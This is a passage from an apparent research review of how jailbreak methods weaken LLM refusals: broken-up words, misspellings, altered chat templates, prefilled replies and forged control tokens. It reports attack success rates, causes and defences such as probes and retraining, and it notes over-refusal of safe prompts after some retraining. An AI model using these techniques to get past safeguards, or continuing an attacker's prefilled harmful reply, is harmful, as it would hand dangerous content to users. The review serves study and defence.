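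There is better agreement on which components are responsible. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which copies information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself. When harmful words were broken up, the gap collapsed in all five models, but attention from the last position to those words fell only in the Qwen and Gemma models, by 11% to 29%. It rose by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. Li and colleagues infer that the feed-forward parts carry much of the signal. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In Qwen3.5-4B, late feed-forward networks produced 73% of the shift that a harmful word causes, and direct attention to the word contributed 1%.

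### Does the tokenizer explain the differences between families?

Li and colleagues sort their models into two groups, concentrated and distributed. In the concentrated group, the Qwen and Gemma models, patching a single layer could close a good part of the gap. In the distributed group, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the recovery was spread over many layers. They note that both distributed models use Google's SentencePiece tokenizer library, while the Qwen models use OpenAI's tiktoken. They add that five models are too few to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training recipe.

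The suggested link rests partly on a mislabelled tokenizer. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama 3 vocabulary combines 100,000 tokens from tiktoken with 28,000 extra tokens for languages other than English. Once the label is corrected, tiktoken vocabularies appear in both groups, and Mistral-7B is the only distributed model left with SentencePiece. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (2024) describes training new tokenizers for Gemma 2 with SentencePiece and for Llama 3 with a different library. If Gemma 3's tokenizer resembles Gemma 2's, both kinds of tokenizer occur in both groups.

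The two patterns may not be distinct. The best single layer restored 30% of the gap in Qwen-2.5-7B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that difference is well within the margins of error. Two of the five models are also successive Qwen generations, so they aren't independent cases. A fair test would hold the tokenizer fixed and vary the safety training, or the reverse. The model families do differ in how easily altered spelling leads to harmful replies, but that difference can't yet be attributed to the tokenizer.

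### Was fragmented text missing from safety training?

Rare word pieces may instead have weak meanings from pretraining onwards, in which case safety training would have little to do with the problem. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the gap in base models. On intact harmful prompts, the average gap was 1.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.6 for Mistral-7B. In the chat versions of the same models, it was 13.6, 15.7 and 9.0.

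The comparison shows that later training creates most of the refusal signal. The researchers also say it rules out weakly represented word pieces as the cause of weaker refusal, but that doesn't follow. They measured the base models on intact prompts, so the result doesn't show how well either version represents broken words. Later training could build a strong refusal signal that still depends on pieces whose meaning the base model represented weakly.

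The researchers then used a scanner to search 30,000 entries from three public safety datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for digits in place of letters, mixed capitals and inserted spaces. It found no deliberately altered prompts. On artificial examples, the scanner caught all the digit substitutions and 99% of the mixed capitals. It caught every prompt with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. The researchers call this good enough because successful attacks use ten or more insertions, although in their own worked example, eight moved a gap from 23 to −5.

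A larger limitation is that the companies behind the five models don't publish their safety data. Public sets are only weak evidence of what it contains, and these three don't represent all public sets either. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced a training set of harmful requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics collected from real use. The set also includes harmless requests rewritten in the same way, so that models don't learn to refuse everything that looks suspicious. Adversarial training data was therefore available by 2024, though it may not have included broken words.

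Models often understand the broken words, as expected from their performance on other unusual splits. When asked what a fragmented harmful word referred to, the five models answered correctly 30% to 60% of the time. This fits the suggestion by Geh and colleagues that pretraining covers unusual splits and safety training doesn't. But the models got the rest wrong, so misunderstanding probably explains some of the missing refusals.

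### Retraining on broken words

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Li and colleagues rewrote half of the harmful prompts in a training set using the same kinds of alteration as the attack, and paired them with refusals. They compared two training methods. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. Both methods trained a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged.

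The table shows results for training runs of the same size. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate when the attacker could try 200 altered copies of each prompt. The second is the share of 250 safe but alarming-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Before | Preference optimization | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 6.0% / 66.8% |
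| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 3.6% | 8.5% / 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 6.0% | 18.0% / 5.6% | 1.5% / 66.8% |

Preference optimization kept the models usable but did not protect them consistently. It appeared to work only on Mistral-7B, and when the researchers repeated that training four times with different random seeds and less data, the attack succeeded on 37%, 25%, 22% and 20% of prompts. Three judge models also disagreed by up to 18 points on the same set of replies, so differences below about 10 points mean little. The training sets for Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were small, and more data might have helped.

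Supervised training stopped most attacks on Llama and Gemma, but it also left those models refusing two thirds of the safe prompts. Li and colleagues count Mistral as a third success with a similar side effect. Mistral's attack success rate hardly changed, but its gap improved. After training, added spaces turned the gap negative for 22% of refused harmful prompts, down from 94%.

To tell a selective repair from a general increase in refusal, the researchers ran the same test with spaces on safe prompts that a model had wrongly leaned towards refusing. A selective repair should make refusals of harmful prompts harder to undo and leave mistaken refusals as easy to undo as before. In Mistral, the share of mistaken refusals that spaces undid fell from 95.5% to 4.0%, so refusals had become harder to undo in general. Qwen-3-4B came closest to a selective repair. The share undone fell from 78.7%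 to 55.1% for harmful prompts and barely changed for safe ones, but successful attacks fell by only one point.

The researchers conclude that a repair requires examples of broken words, but that these examples aren't enough on their own. A control in their appendix weakens the claim that they are required. Supervised training on clean prompts alone made Llama refuse 67.6% of safe prompts, about the same as when altered prompts were included, and gave most of the same protection against the gap. Both versions seem to have made Llama refuse more in general, with the broken words adding little. The retraining results are therefore compatible with the training-data account but don't confirm it.

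A better training method might still work. Including harmless prompts with broken words, following the approach in *WildTeaming at Scale*, would at least stop a model from treating odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. The range of splits used in training also matters. When Steger and colleagues trained a model on varied splits, a sampling method that reached only some of the possible splits left the model weaker against splits chosen by a search. They didn't test refusals, so the result may not carry over.

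Some measures outside the training process did better. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen-3-4B often wrote out the intended word before it answered, and attack success fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. When models without such a mode were instructed to analyse the request before answering, Mistral's refusals of altered prompts rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Llama-Guard-3, a filter placed in front of the model, cut attack success to 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral, and raised mistaken refusals by less than one percentage point. But the attack in that test didn't target the filter, and Geh and colleagues had shown that an earlier version misses more requests when the attacker picks the tokens.

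### Evidence from misspellings and other languages

*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) also traces weakened refusal to the tokenizer. It tested harmful requests in English, in the mixture of Hindi and English that people use in text messages, and in that mixture with the sensitive words misspelled by sound ("dezain" for "design"). On Llama-3-8B, attack success rose from 6% in English to 34% in the mixture and 63% with the misspellings. On GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 10% to 24% to 50%. Nearly all the replies from both models were relevant to the request, so the models had understood it. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged about 61% of the English prompts but about 7% of the misspelled ones.

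Aswal and Jaiswal call tokenization the root cause, but these results don't establish that. No experiment changed how words were split into tokens while keeping the spelling fixed. About half of the rise in attack success on Llama came from mixing languages, before any words were misspelled. On Gemma 1.1 and Mistral-7B, misspelling lowered the success rate slightly. All four models date from 2024.

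Their analysis of Llama-3-8B's internals is more informative. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones, then tested them on misspelled prompts. The classifiers were about 99% accurate from layers 7 to 17, but by layer 24 they did no better than chance. So the model's middle layers represent the harm in a misspelled request, but its later layers no longer represent it as they do for English. The researchers also froze the first part of the network and trained the rest to respond to misspelled prompts as it did to English ones, without using any examples of refusal. Attack success fell from 46% to 22% on an automatically generated set. This result covers only harmful prompts, so the drop could reflect a general rise in refusals, like the one that spoiled the supervised training above.

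Languages offer a natural comparison because tokenizers split some of them into many more pieces than English. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesizes that heavy splitting keeps refusal training from carrying over to those languages. This is hard to test because the same languages are also scarce in training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose, although only 24 of the results were statistically significant. The paper warns that the shortage of data probably explains part of the relationship.

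Some results don't fit the hypothesis. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports high refusal rates in several low-resource languages, including 61.6% for Mistral-7B in Punjabi. It also rules out missing script coverage as a source of inconsistent safety, because two multilingual tokenizers could encode every prompt. But the tested models used different tokenizers, and a tokenizer can cover a script completely and still split its words into small pieces.

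Aziz and colleagues offer the most developed rival account. They compared 23 languages on three models and found that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in well-resourced languages to 43.9% in poorly resourced ones. The harmfulness direction learned from well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the others, which suggests that the models could usually still recognise the harm. But the harmful prompts scored lower along that direction, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals. Splitting words into many pieces and having little training data could each lower the scores, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

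Aziz and colleagues also made refusal more selective without retraining the models. They used a small classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, to choose whether to add or remove the harmfulness direction. The refusal rate for harmful prompts then exceeded the rate for harmless ones by 54.5 percentage points, compared with about 34 in the unmodified models. For these languages, the models already contained much of the information needed to refuse selectively. The same may be true for English words broken into unfamiliar pieces. If so, the problem with the supervised training was that it raised refusal in general instead of using that information.

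## Why does refusal depend on the exact chat template?

Refusals can also weaken when only the layout around a request changes. In safety training, nearly every refusal comes directly after the header that opens the assistant's turn. The training therefore includes few examples of refusing when that header is missing, when something unexpected follows it, or when a harmful reply has already begun. The exact template isn't always necessary, though. Several models kept refusing under a complete template from another model family, and some newer ones refuse even after someone else has written the start of their reply.

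### Prompts that depart from the template

Jiang and colleagues named this weakness ChatBug. In 2024 they sent the AdvBench requests to eight models and changed the prompt in two ways. A format mismatch alters or omits the markers and role names. A message overflow keeps the template but extends the attacker's text past the assistant header, which prefills the start of the reply and leaves the model to continue it.

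The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful reply, according to a judge model. In the last column, every reply began with the same short, agreeable phrase.

| Model | Normal template | No control tokens | OpenAI's ChatML | Vicuna's template | Reply opened by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | (its own) | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% | 83.8% |
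| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | not tested | 77.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | not possible | not possible | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | not possible | not possible | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | not possible | not possible | 24.2% |

Llama 3 gave no harmful replies under its own template, but it gave harmful replies to half the requests when the control tokens were removed. A complete foreign template hardly affected it. Llama 3's tokenizer has no reserved ids for ChatML's markers, so the model probably received them as ordinary text, but it still refused. For the Llama and Mistral models, a recognisable boundary between request and reply seems to matter more than which tokens mark it. Mistral even gave fewer harmful replies under the two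 foreign templates than under its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers between templates, but in their results for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, a foreign template was about as damaging as no template.

The researchers also measured how much the missing tokens change the model's predictions. They compared the joint probability of the first ten tokens of a harmful reply with and without the template. Averaged over 50 requests, removing the template raised this probability by a factor of about 10^10, or about ten per token. A probability that starts close to zero can grow that much and still be small, so the attack success rates are a better guide to the practical risk.

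Departing from the template can also make other jailbreaks more effective, so a model that resists them inside the template may not resist them outside it. GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak prompts by mutating older ones, succeeded on 7.3% of requests to Llama 2 in the normal template and on 83.3% without control tokens.

### One space after the template

A much smaller change, a single space after the finished template, was enough to make some models answer harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) discovered this in Vicuna through a mistake in another experiment, as they report in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*. They then tested eight open models on 100 requests from AdvBench. The attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 36% to 100% for Guanaco-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B.

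Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected, but the effect is clear only in those four. Falcon-7B already refused few requests, and its rate rose from 73% to 84%. MPT-7B went from 15% to 21%, a difference of six requests. Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 rose to 3%. The researchers identified harmful replies by phrase matching, and when they read 80 replies, they agreed with 74 of the labels.

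A user can't cause this by typing a space at the end of a message, because the template adds the end marker and the assistant header after the message. An attacker would need control over the template. But a developer could add the space by accident, and it would be hard to spot in a long template.

Tokenizers normally join a space to the word after it, so a space on its own is an unusual token that occurs in only a few kinds of text. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 web texts through the models' tokenizers and found that a lone space most often came before a number. The models had apparently learned this pattern, since none of them began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did after the added space. A reply that begins with "1." is likely to become a list of steps, and refusals rarely start that way.

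The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 was unaffected while Vicuna and Guanaco, which use the same tokenizer, were not. Llama 2 starts every reply with a lone space, so an added space only supplies a token it would have generated anyway. To test whether this matters, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instruction examples, but put a space in front of each example for one copy. The attack then succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary copy and 23% on the other. Because the two copies differed only in their training, the result shows that training a model with a token in that position can protect refusals. The research on broken words lacks a comparison like this, with the tokenizer held fixed. The protection was narrow, however, since adding punctuation marks instead of a space still worked on the retrained model.

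The added space did far less harm to the model's general ability. Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics problems dropped only a little.

### Why the opening carries the rest of the reply

A space or a missing header changes only the prompt, and its most direct effect is on the first token of the reply. To see why so much follows from one token, it helps to write out the probability of a whole reply. A model produces a reply h, made up of tokens h₁ to hₙ, with the probability

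P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × … × P(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, including its template. Each factor depends on everything before it.

Suppose a base model has a 0.4 chance of starting a harmful reply with a certain token, and a 0.5 chance of completing the reply once it has started. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.2. Safety training could make the reply very rare by lowering only the first chance. If that falls to 0.0001, the probability of the whole reply drops to 0.00005, or one in 20,000, and the model will look safe in any test where it writes its own opening. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the probability is 0.5. A trailing space works less directly, by raising the chance that the model writes the first token itself.

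Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real safety training does something close to this, and they call the result shallow safety alignment. Their first evidence comes from base models, which have no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training can prevent many harmful replies just by making these openings more likely. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

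They also compared the chat and base versions of each model on harmful answers, token by token, using KL divergence, which is larger the more the two versions' next-token predictions differ. The difference was greatest at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. So once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training.

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers collect training data. One main method trains the model on example refusals written by people, who have no reason to begin a refusal with half of a harmful answer. The other method rewards or penalises replies that the model writes itself. Once the model has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

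Researchers tested this directly by giving Llama 2's chat version the start of a harmful answer and letting it continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five. When the researchers varied the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens, 54.9% of the requests led to harmful replies, since random selection can produce opening tokens that begin an answer instead of a refusal.

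### Training a model to refuse later

If refusal depends on the opening because training covers only the opening, training on later positions should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them. The success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a forty-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. Varying the random settings now worked 11.3% of the time. On AdvBench, the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a suffix to add to the request, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model lost little general quality, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

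Jiang and colleagues had similar success with Vicuna. After 20 training passes over examples of both ChatBug attacks, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.28 to 6.02, a drop they describe as significant. Two milder defences lowered the score by about as much and protected less. With a safety reminder in the system message, the score fell to 6.07 and the fixed agreeable opening still worked 63.3% of the time. With a method that makes unsafe tokens less likely during generation, the score fell to 5.93 and the same attack worked 90.0% of the time. The retrained model was tested on the same kinds of attack it was trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with a new departure from the template.

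Later work found that this kind of training protects less well against long prefills. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) took its prefills from the start of harmful answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. That is far more often than the unmodified model, which refused in 0% to 1.3% of cases, but well short of the protection Qi and colleagues measured at forty tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted short prefills well, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

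Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure later in the reply. Their test may overstate the failures because it relied on matching phrases in the next 50 tokens.

The added protection was also fragile. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the retrained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. The retraining also gave almost no protection against AutoDAN, a jailbreak that rewrites the prompt, which succeeded on 94% of requests to the retrained model and 92% of requests to the original.

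### Prefill in newer models

ChatBug's message overflow still worked on many models in early 2026. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. They wrote a short passage that sounds like a model planning to help with the request, and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. Only the passage's position relative to the assistant header differed between the two conditions.

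When placed at the end of the user's message, the strongest version of the passage raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points for models answering directly and 2.8 points for models that reasoned first. When placed at the start of the reply, it raised the rate by 41.4 and 34.6 points, respectively. The most extreme case was ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, whose rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

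Li, Zhen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the gap in training that Qi and colleagues described, in which models learn to judge text before the assistant header and to continue text after it. The other is that a model gives most of its attention to the latest tokens. When the passage is in the user's message, the latest tokens are the harmless markers of the header, but in a prefill they are the attacker's words. The researchers present this second argument as a simplified proof, but it depends largely on the assumption that nearly all attention goes to the last few tokens.

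Reasoning made prefill attacks less successful in the most resistant model family. On AdvBench, the attack success rate for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was 0% when it reasoned before answering and 35.2% when it did not, with the strongest prefill in both cases. A reasoning model can identify its opening as a mistake before it writes the answer. Reasoning helped less in other models. Across nine reasoning models on another benchmark, SorryBench, the success rate was 32.5% with the passage in the reply and 11.8% with it in the user's message. These figures count a reply as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, and the judge model flagged reasoning somewhat too often. For the answers alone, the rates were 16.6% and 8.5%.

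Commercial models differed even more. The table gives the results on AdvBench for models that were current at the turn of the year.

| Model and interface | No attack | Reply opened by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with a set prefix | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
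| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

(The paper's text attributes the Gemini 3 Flash figures to Gemini 3 Pro. The ones here follow its table of results.)

The two DeepSeek rows show the effect of the interface. Text completion is meant for filling in or continuing a passage rather than for conversation. With no attack, the model gave harmful replies to 40.6% of requests through text completion and 1.7% through the chat interface. This gap resembles the one Jiang and colleagues found when they removed the control tokens.

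Low rates in the table can have different causes. Anthropic's service allowed prefills for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model's 3.5% rate is evidence that it resisted the attack. Grok's service has a separate safety mechanism that returned error messages. The researchers also placed the passage in an assistant message for GPT-5.2, but the service may have treated that message as a finished turn and opened a new one, in which case the model never had to continue the attacker's words.

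The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to conflict with the low refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues. Besides using a different model, those tests prefilled 100 tokens of an actual harmful answer, while the prefill here only announced a plan and contained no harmful detail. A model can be robust to a prefilled plan and still fail when the prefill contains part of the answer. This difference may also explain why GPT-OSS models did comparatively well here, although a prefill of just 25 tokens of harmful text had cut their refusal rate to below 10%.

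Removing prefill hurts developers who use it to control the format of an answer. In January 2026, when Li, Zhen and colleagues ran their study, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all documented ways for customers to set the opening of a reply or request plain text completion. Providers can drop these features from one model to the next, so the list may have changed since. Anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its reply whatever the provider decides.

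### The refusal signal at the assistant header

If models learn to refuse right after the assistant header, their internal signs of refusal may be concentrated there too. In the subtitle of "Why safeguarded ships run aground?" (2025, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, 2026), Chak Tou Leong and colleagues propose that safety mechanisms "tend to be anchored in the template region", meaning the fixed tokens that the template adds around a message.

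Zhang, Estornell and colleagues turned a similar idea into a defence. While a model writes a reply, their software runs a check at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation so far, adds a new assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If the model refuses in the copy, the software ends the real reply with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. The user doesn't see these checks unless one triggers a refusal.

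The defence uses the weakness that Qi and colleagues found. A new header returns the model to the point where it was trained to refuse, and the harmful text it has already written is now part of its input. With this defence, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful prefill.

A second version adds the header and, without generating any text, passes the model's internal vector at that position to a probe, a simple classifier trained on harmful and harmless conversations. In models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek, the probe classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples correctly. A probe applied to the last ordinary token of the reply did worse in every model. Of the header's tokens, the role name "assistant" often gave the clearest signal. That name is an ordinary token in many templates, so the signal isn't confined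 to reserved ids.

The next table compares defences on Gemma-2-9B. The middle columns show how often each defence stopped a harmful reply to two sets of requests after a 500-token prefill. The last column shows mistaken refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words.

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on late refusals | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
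| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate filter | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Fresh header, model writes on | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Fresh header, probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The probe did best, but the last column makes the added checks look better than they are. The first two rows count the model's own refusals, while the other four count only the prompts that the added check flagged. Adding a probe to Gemma wouldn't reduce its mistaken refusals from 14.0% to 0.4%, because the model would still refuse the same safe prompts.

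Llama Guard 4 was nearly as good at stopping the harmful replies, but it wrongly flagged 13.2% of the questions in a general knowledge test, compared with 0.3% for the probe. The probe was also much faster because it reuses computation the model has already done. A check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate filter needed almost 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

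The probe's success doesn't prove that refusal is located in the header. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe detected harmful replies almost perfectly, but adding a header and letting the model continue produced far fewer refusals. Information about the harm was evidently present at that position, but the model didn't act on it. This matches what Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. A new header seems to make a model assess its own text, but whether it then refuses depends on how well the developer trained it to refuse.

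On Gemma-2-9B, the probe also cut the success of four standard jailbreaks from over 50% to 2% on average. All four are older than the probe, and an attacker who knew about it might look for text that it misclassifies. The defence requires control over the software that runs the model. Customers of a hosted service can't read the model's internal vectors, and anyone running an open model can switch the checks off.

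### Fine-tuning under one template and deploying under another

Companies often fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, which can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that how much refusals weaken depends on the template. They fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with or without a safety prompt (a system message telling the model to be helpful and avoid harm). They then tested each model with and without that prompt on 400 harmful requests, and counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score on a five-point scale.

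| Fine-tuning | Deployment | Llama 2: maths score | Llama 2: harmful replies | GPT-3.5 Turbo: maths score | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No safety prompt | 20.3% | 2.8% | 71.1% | 27.3% |
| None | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 0.8% |
| No safety prompt | No safety prompt | 33.4% | 11.0% | 72.7% | 22.8% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% | 73.1% | 27.0% |
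| No safety prompt | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% | 72.4% | 4.5% |

Lyu and colleagues found that using the same template for fine-tuning and deployment gave the highest mathematics scores but weakened refusals the most. Using the same template is the usual advice, because models do best on familiar input. With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment, Llama 2's rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 18.1%. When the prompt appeared only at deployment, the rate was only 1.1%, and the model kept most of its gain in mathematics. Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

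A likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply with any request in the format used for training. If the safety prompt precedes every mathematics problem during fine-tuning, the model learns to treat that prompt as a cue to answer. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning preserves its earlier association with refusing. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

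Changing the template after fine-tuning doesn't by itself preserve refusals. Refusals still weakened noticeably when Llama 2 was fine-tuned with one safety prompt and deployed with another. When it was fine-tuned without a safety prompt, harmful replies rose from 11.0% in the template used for training to 20.5% in a second template that also lacked a safety prompt. The protection seems to come from a safety prompt whose effect fine-tuning hasn't weakened.

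The strategy also worked on two other datasets. After fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction set, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 2.5% of the requests when the safety prompt was used only at deployment, and to 21.5% when it was also used during fine-tuning. The strategy gave weaker protection against attacks that search for a jailbreak. One such attack, GCG, succeeded 15% of the time on the Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics without the safety prompt and deployed with it, compared with 2% before fine-tuning.

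Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data is a more obvious remedy, but it has the same limitation as other safety training. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies, and harmful replies to similar requests dropped to nearly zero for most combinations of templates. They then wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. When the safety prompt was used during both fine-tuning and deployment, the model complied with 12% of these requests despite the added refusals. When the prompt was used only at deployment, the model complied with 4% with the added refusals and 5% without them.

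Qi and colleagues addressed the same problem by focusing on the first few tokens of the reply. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples had raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes at the start of the reply. They therefore designed a training method that penalises changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later ones lightly. After a longer run on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with this method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4% respectively, and the method caused almost no loss in the quality of the summaries. The loss was larger on mathematics, where Llama 2 scored 37.4% with the method and 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

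This method preserves the refusal at the start of the reply but leaves later tokens as vulnerable to a prefill as before. The probe of Zhang, Estornell and colleagues was more reliable at those later positions. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions, it still detected more than 99% of harmful replies following a 100-token prefill. Fine-tuning had removed much of the model's tendency to refuse but barely changed the internal signal of harm at the header.

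## Who can put control tokens into a model's input?

Only someone who controls the software that builds the prompt can remove the template's markers or add a space after them, but inserting a control token often requires much less access. With most open models, anyone whose text ends up in a message can insert one by typing its marker, including someone who wrote a web page that an agent later reads. Whoever wrote the chat template can also insert control tokens, and people who download open models often get the template from a stranger.

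### One encoder for two kinds of text

The chat template usually joins its own text and the messages into one string before the tokenizer scans it for markers. The string doesn't record who wrote which characters, so the tokenizer gives the same id to a marker from the template and an identical one from a message.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, demonstrated this with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The tokenizer encoded the marker that opens the assistant's turn as a single id, 32001. With the split_special_tokens option turned on, it encoded the same characters as six ordinary ids. Hugging Face added this option to its Transformers library in August 2023, but it is off by default.

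Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called the flaw equivalent to SQL injection. SQL injection works on websites that build a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A visitor who types the character that closes the text field can follow it with commands of their own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. The comparison suggests a similar fix for chat templates, encoding messages separately from the template. This fix is less complete, because a language model can still follow an instruction made of ordinary tokens.

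### What the splitting option misses

*Nameless Tokenization*, which found all 256 tokenizers it audited forgeable by default, also tested whether the splitting option helps. The researchers started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code from the repository. For each remaining model, they rendered sample conversations to see which control tokens the template uses. They then placed those markers in a user message alone, inside a sentence, repeated, between line breaks, and in variant Unicode characters. A tokenizer counted as forgeable if any of these attempts produced a reserved id.

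Hugging Face's template function, which takes a list of messages and returns the finished prompt, doesn't handle typed markers correctly. In the audit, 255 of the 256 tokenizers were forgeable through that function as well, and switching on the splitting option still left 145 forgeable. Willison had suggested that the function should handle typed markers correctly, though he wanted confirmation.

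| Developer | Tokenizers audited | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 56.6% |

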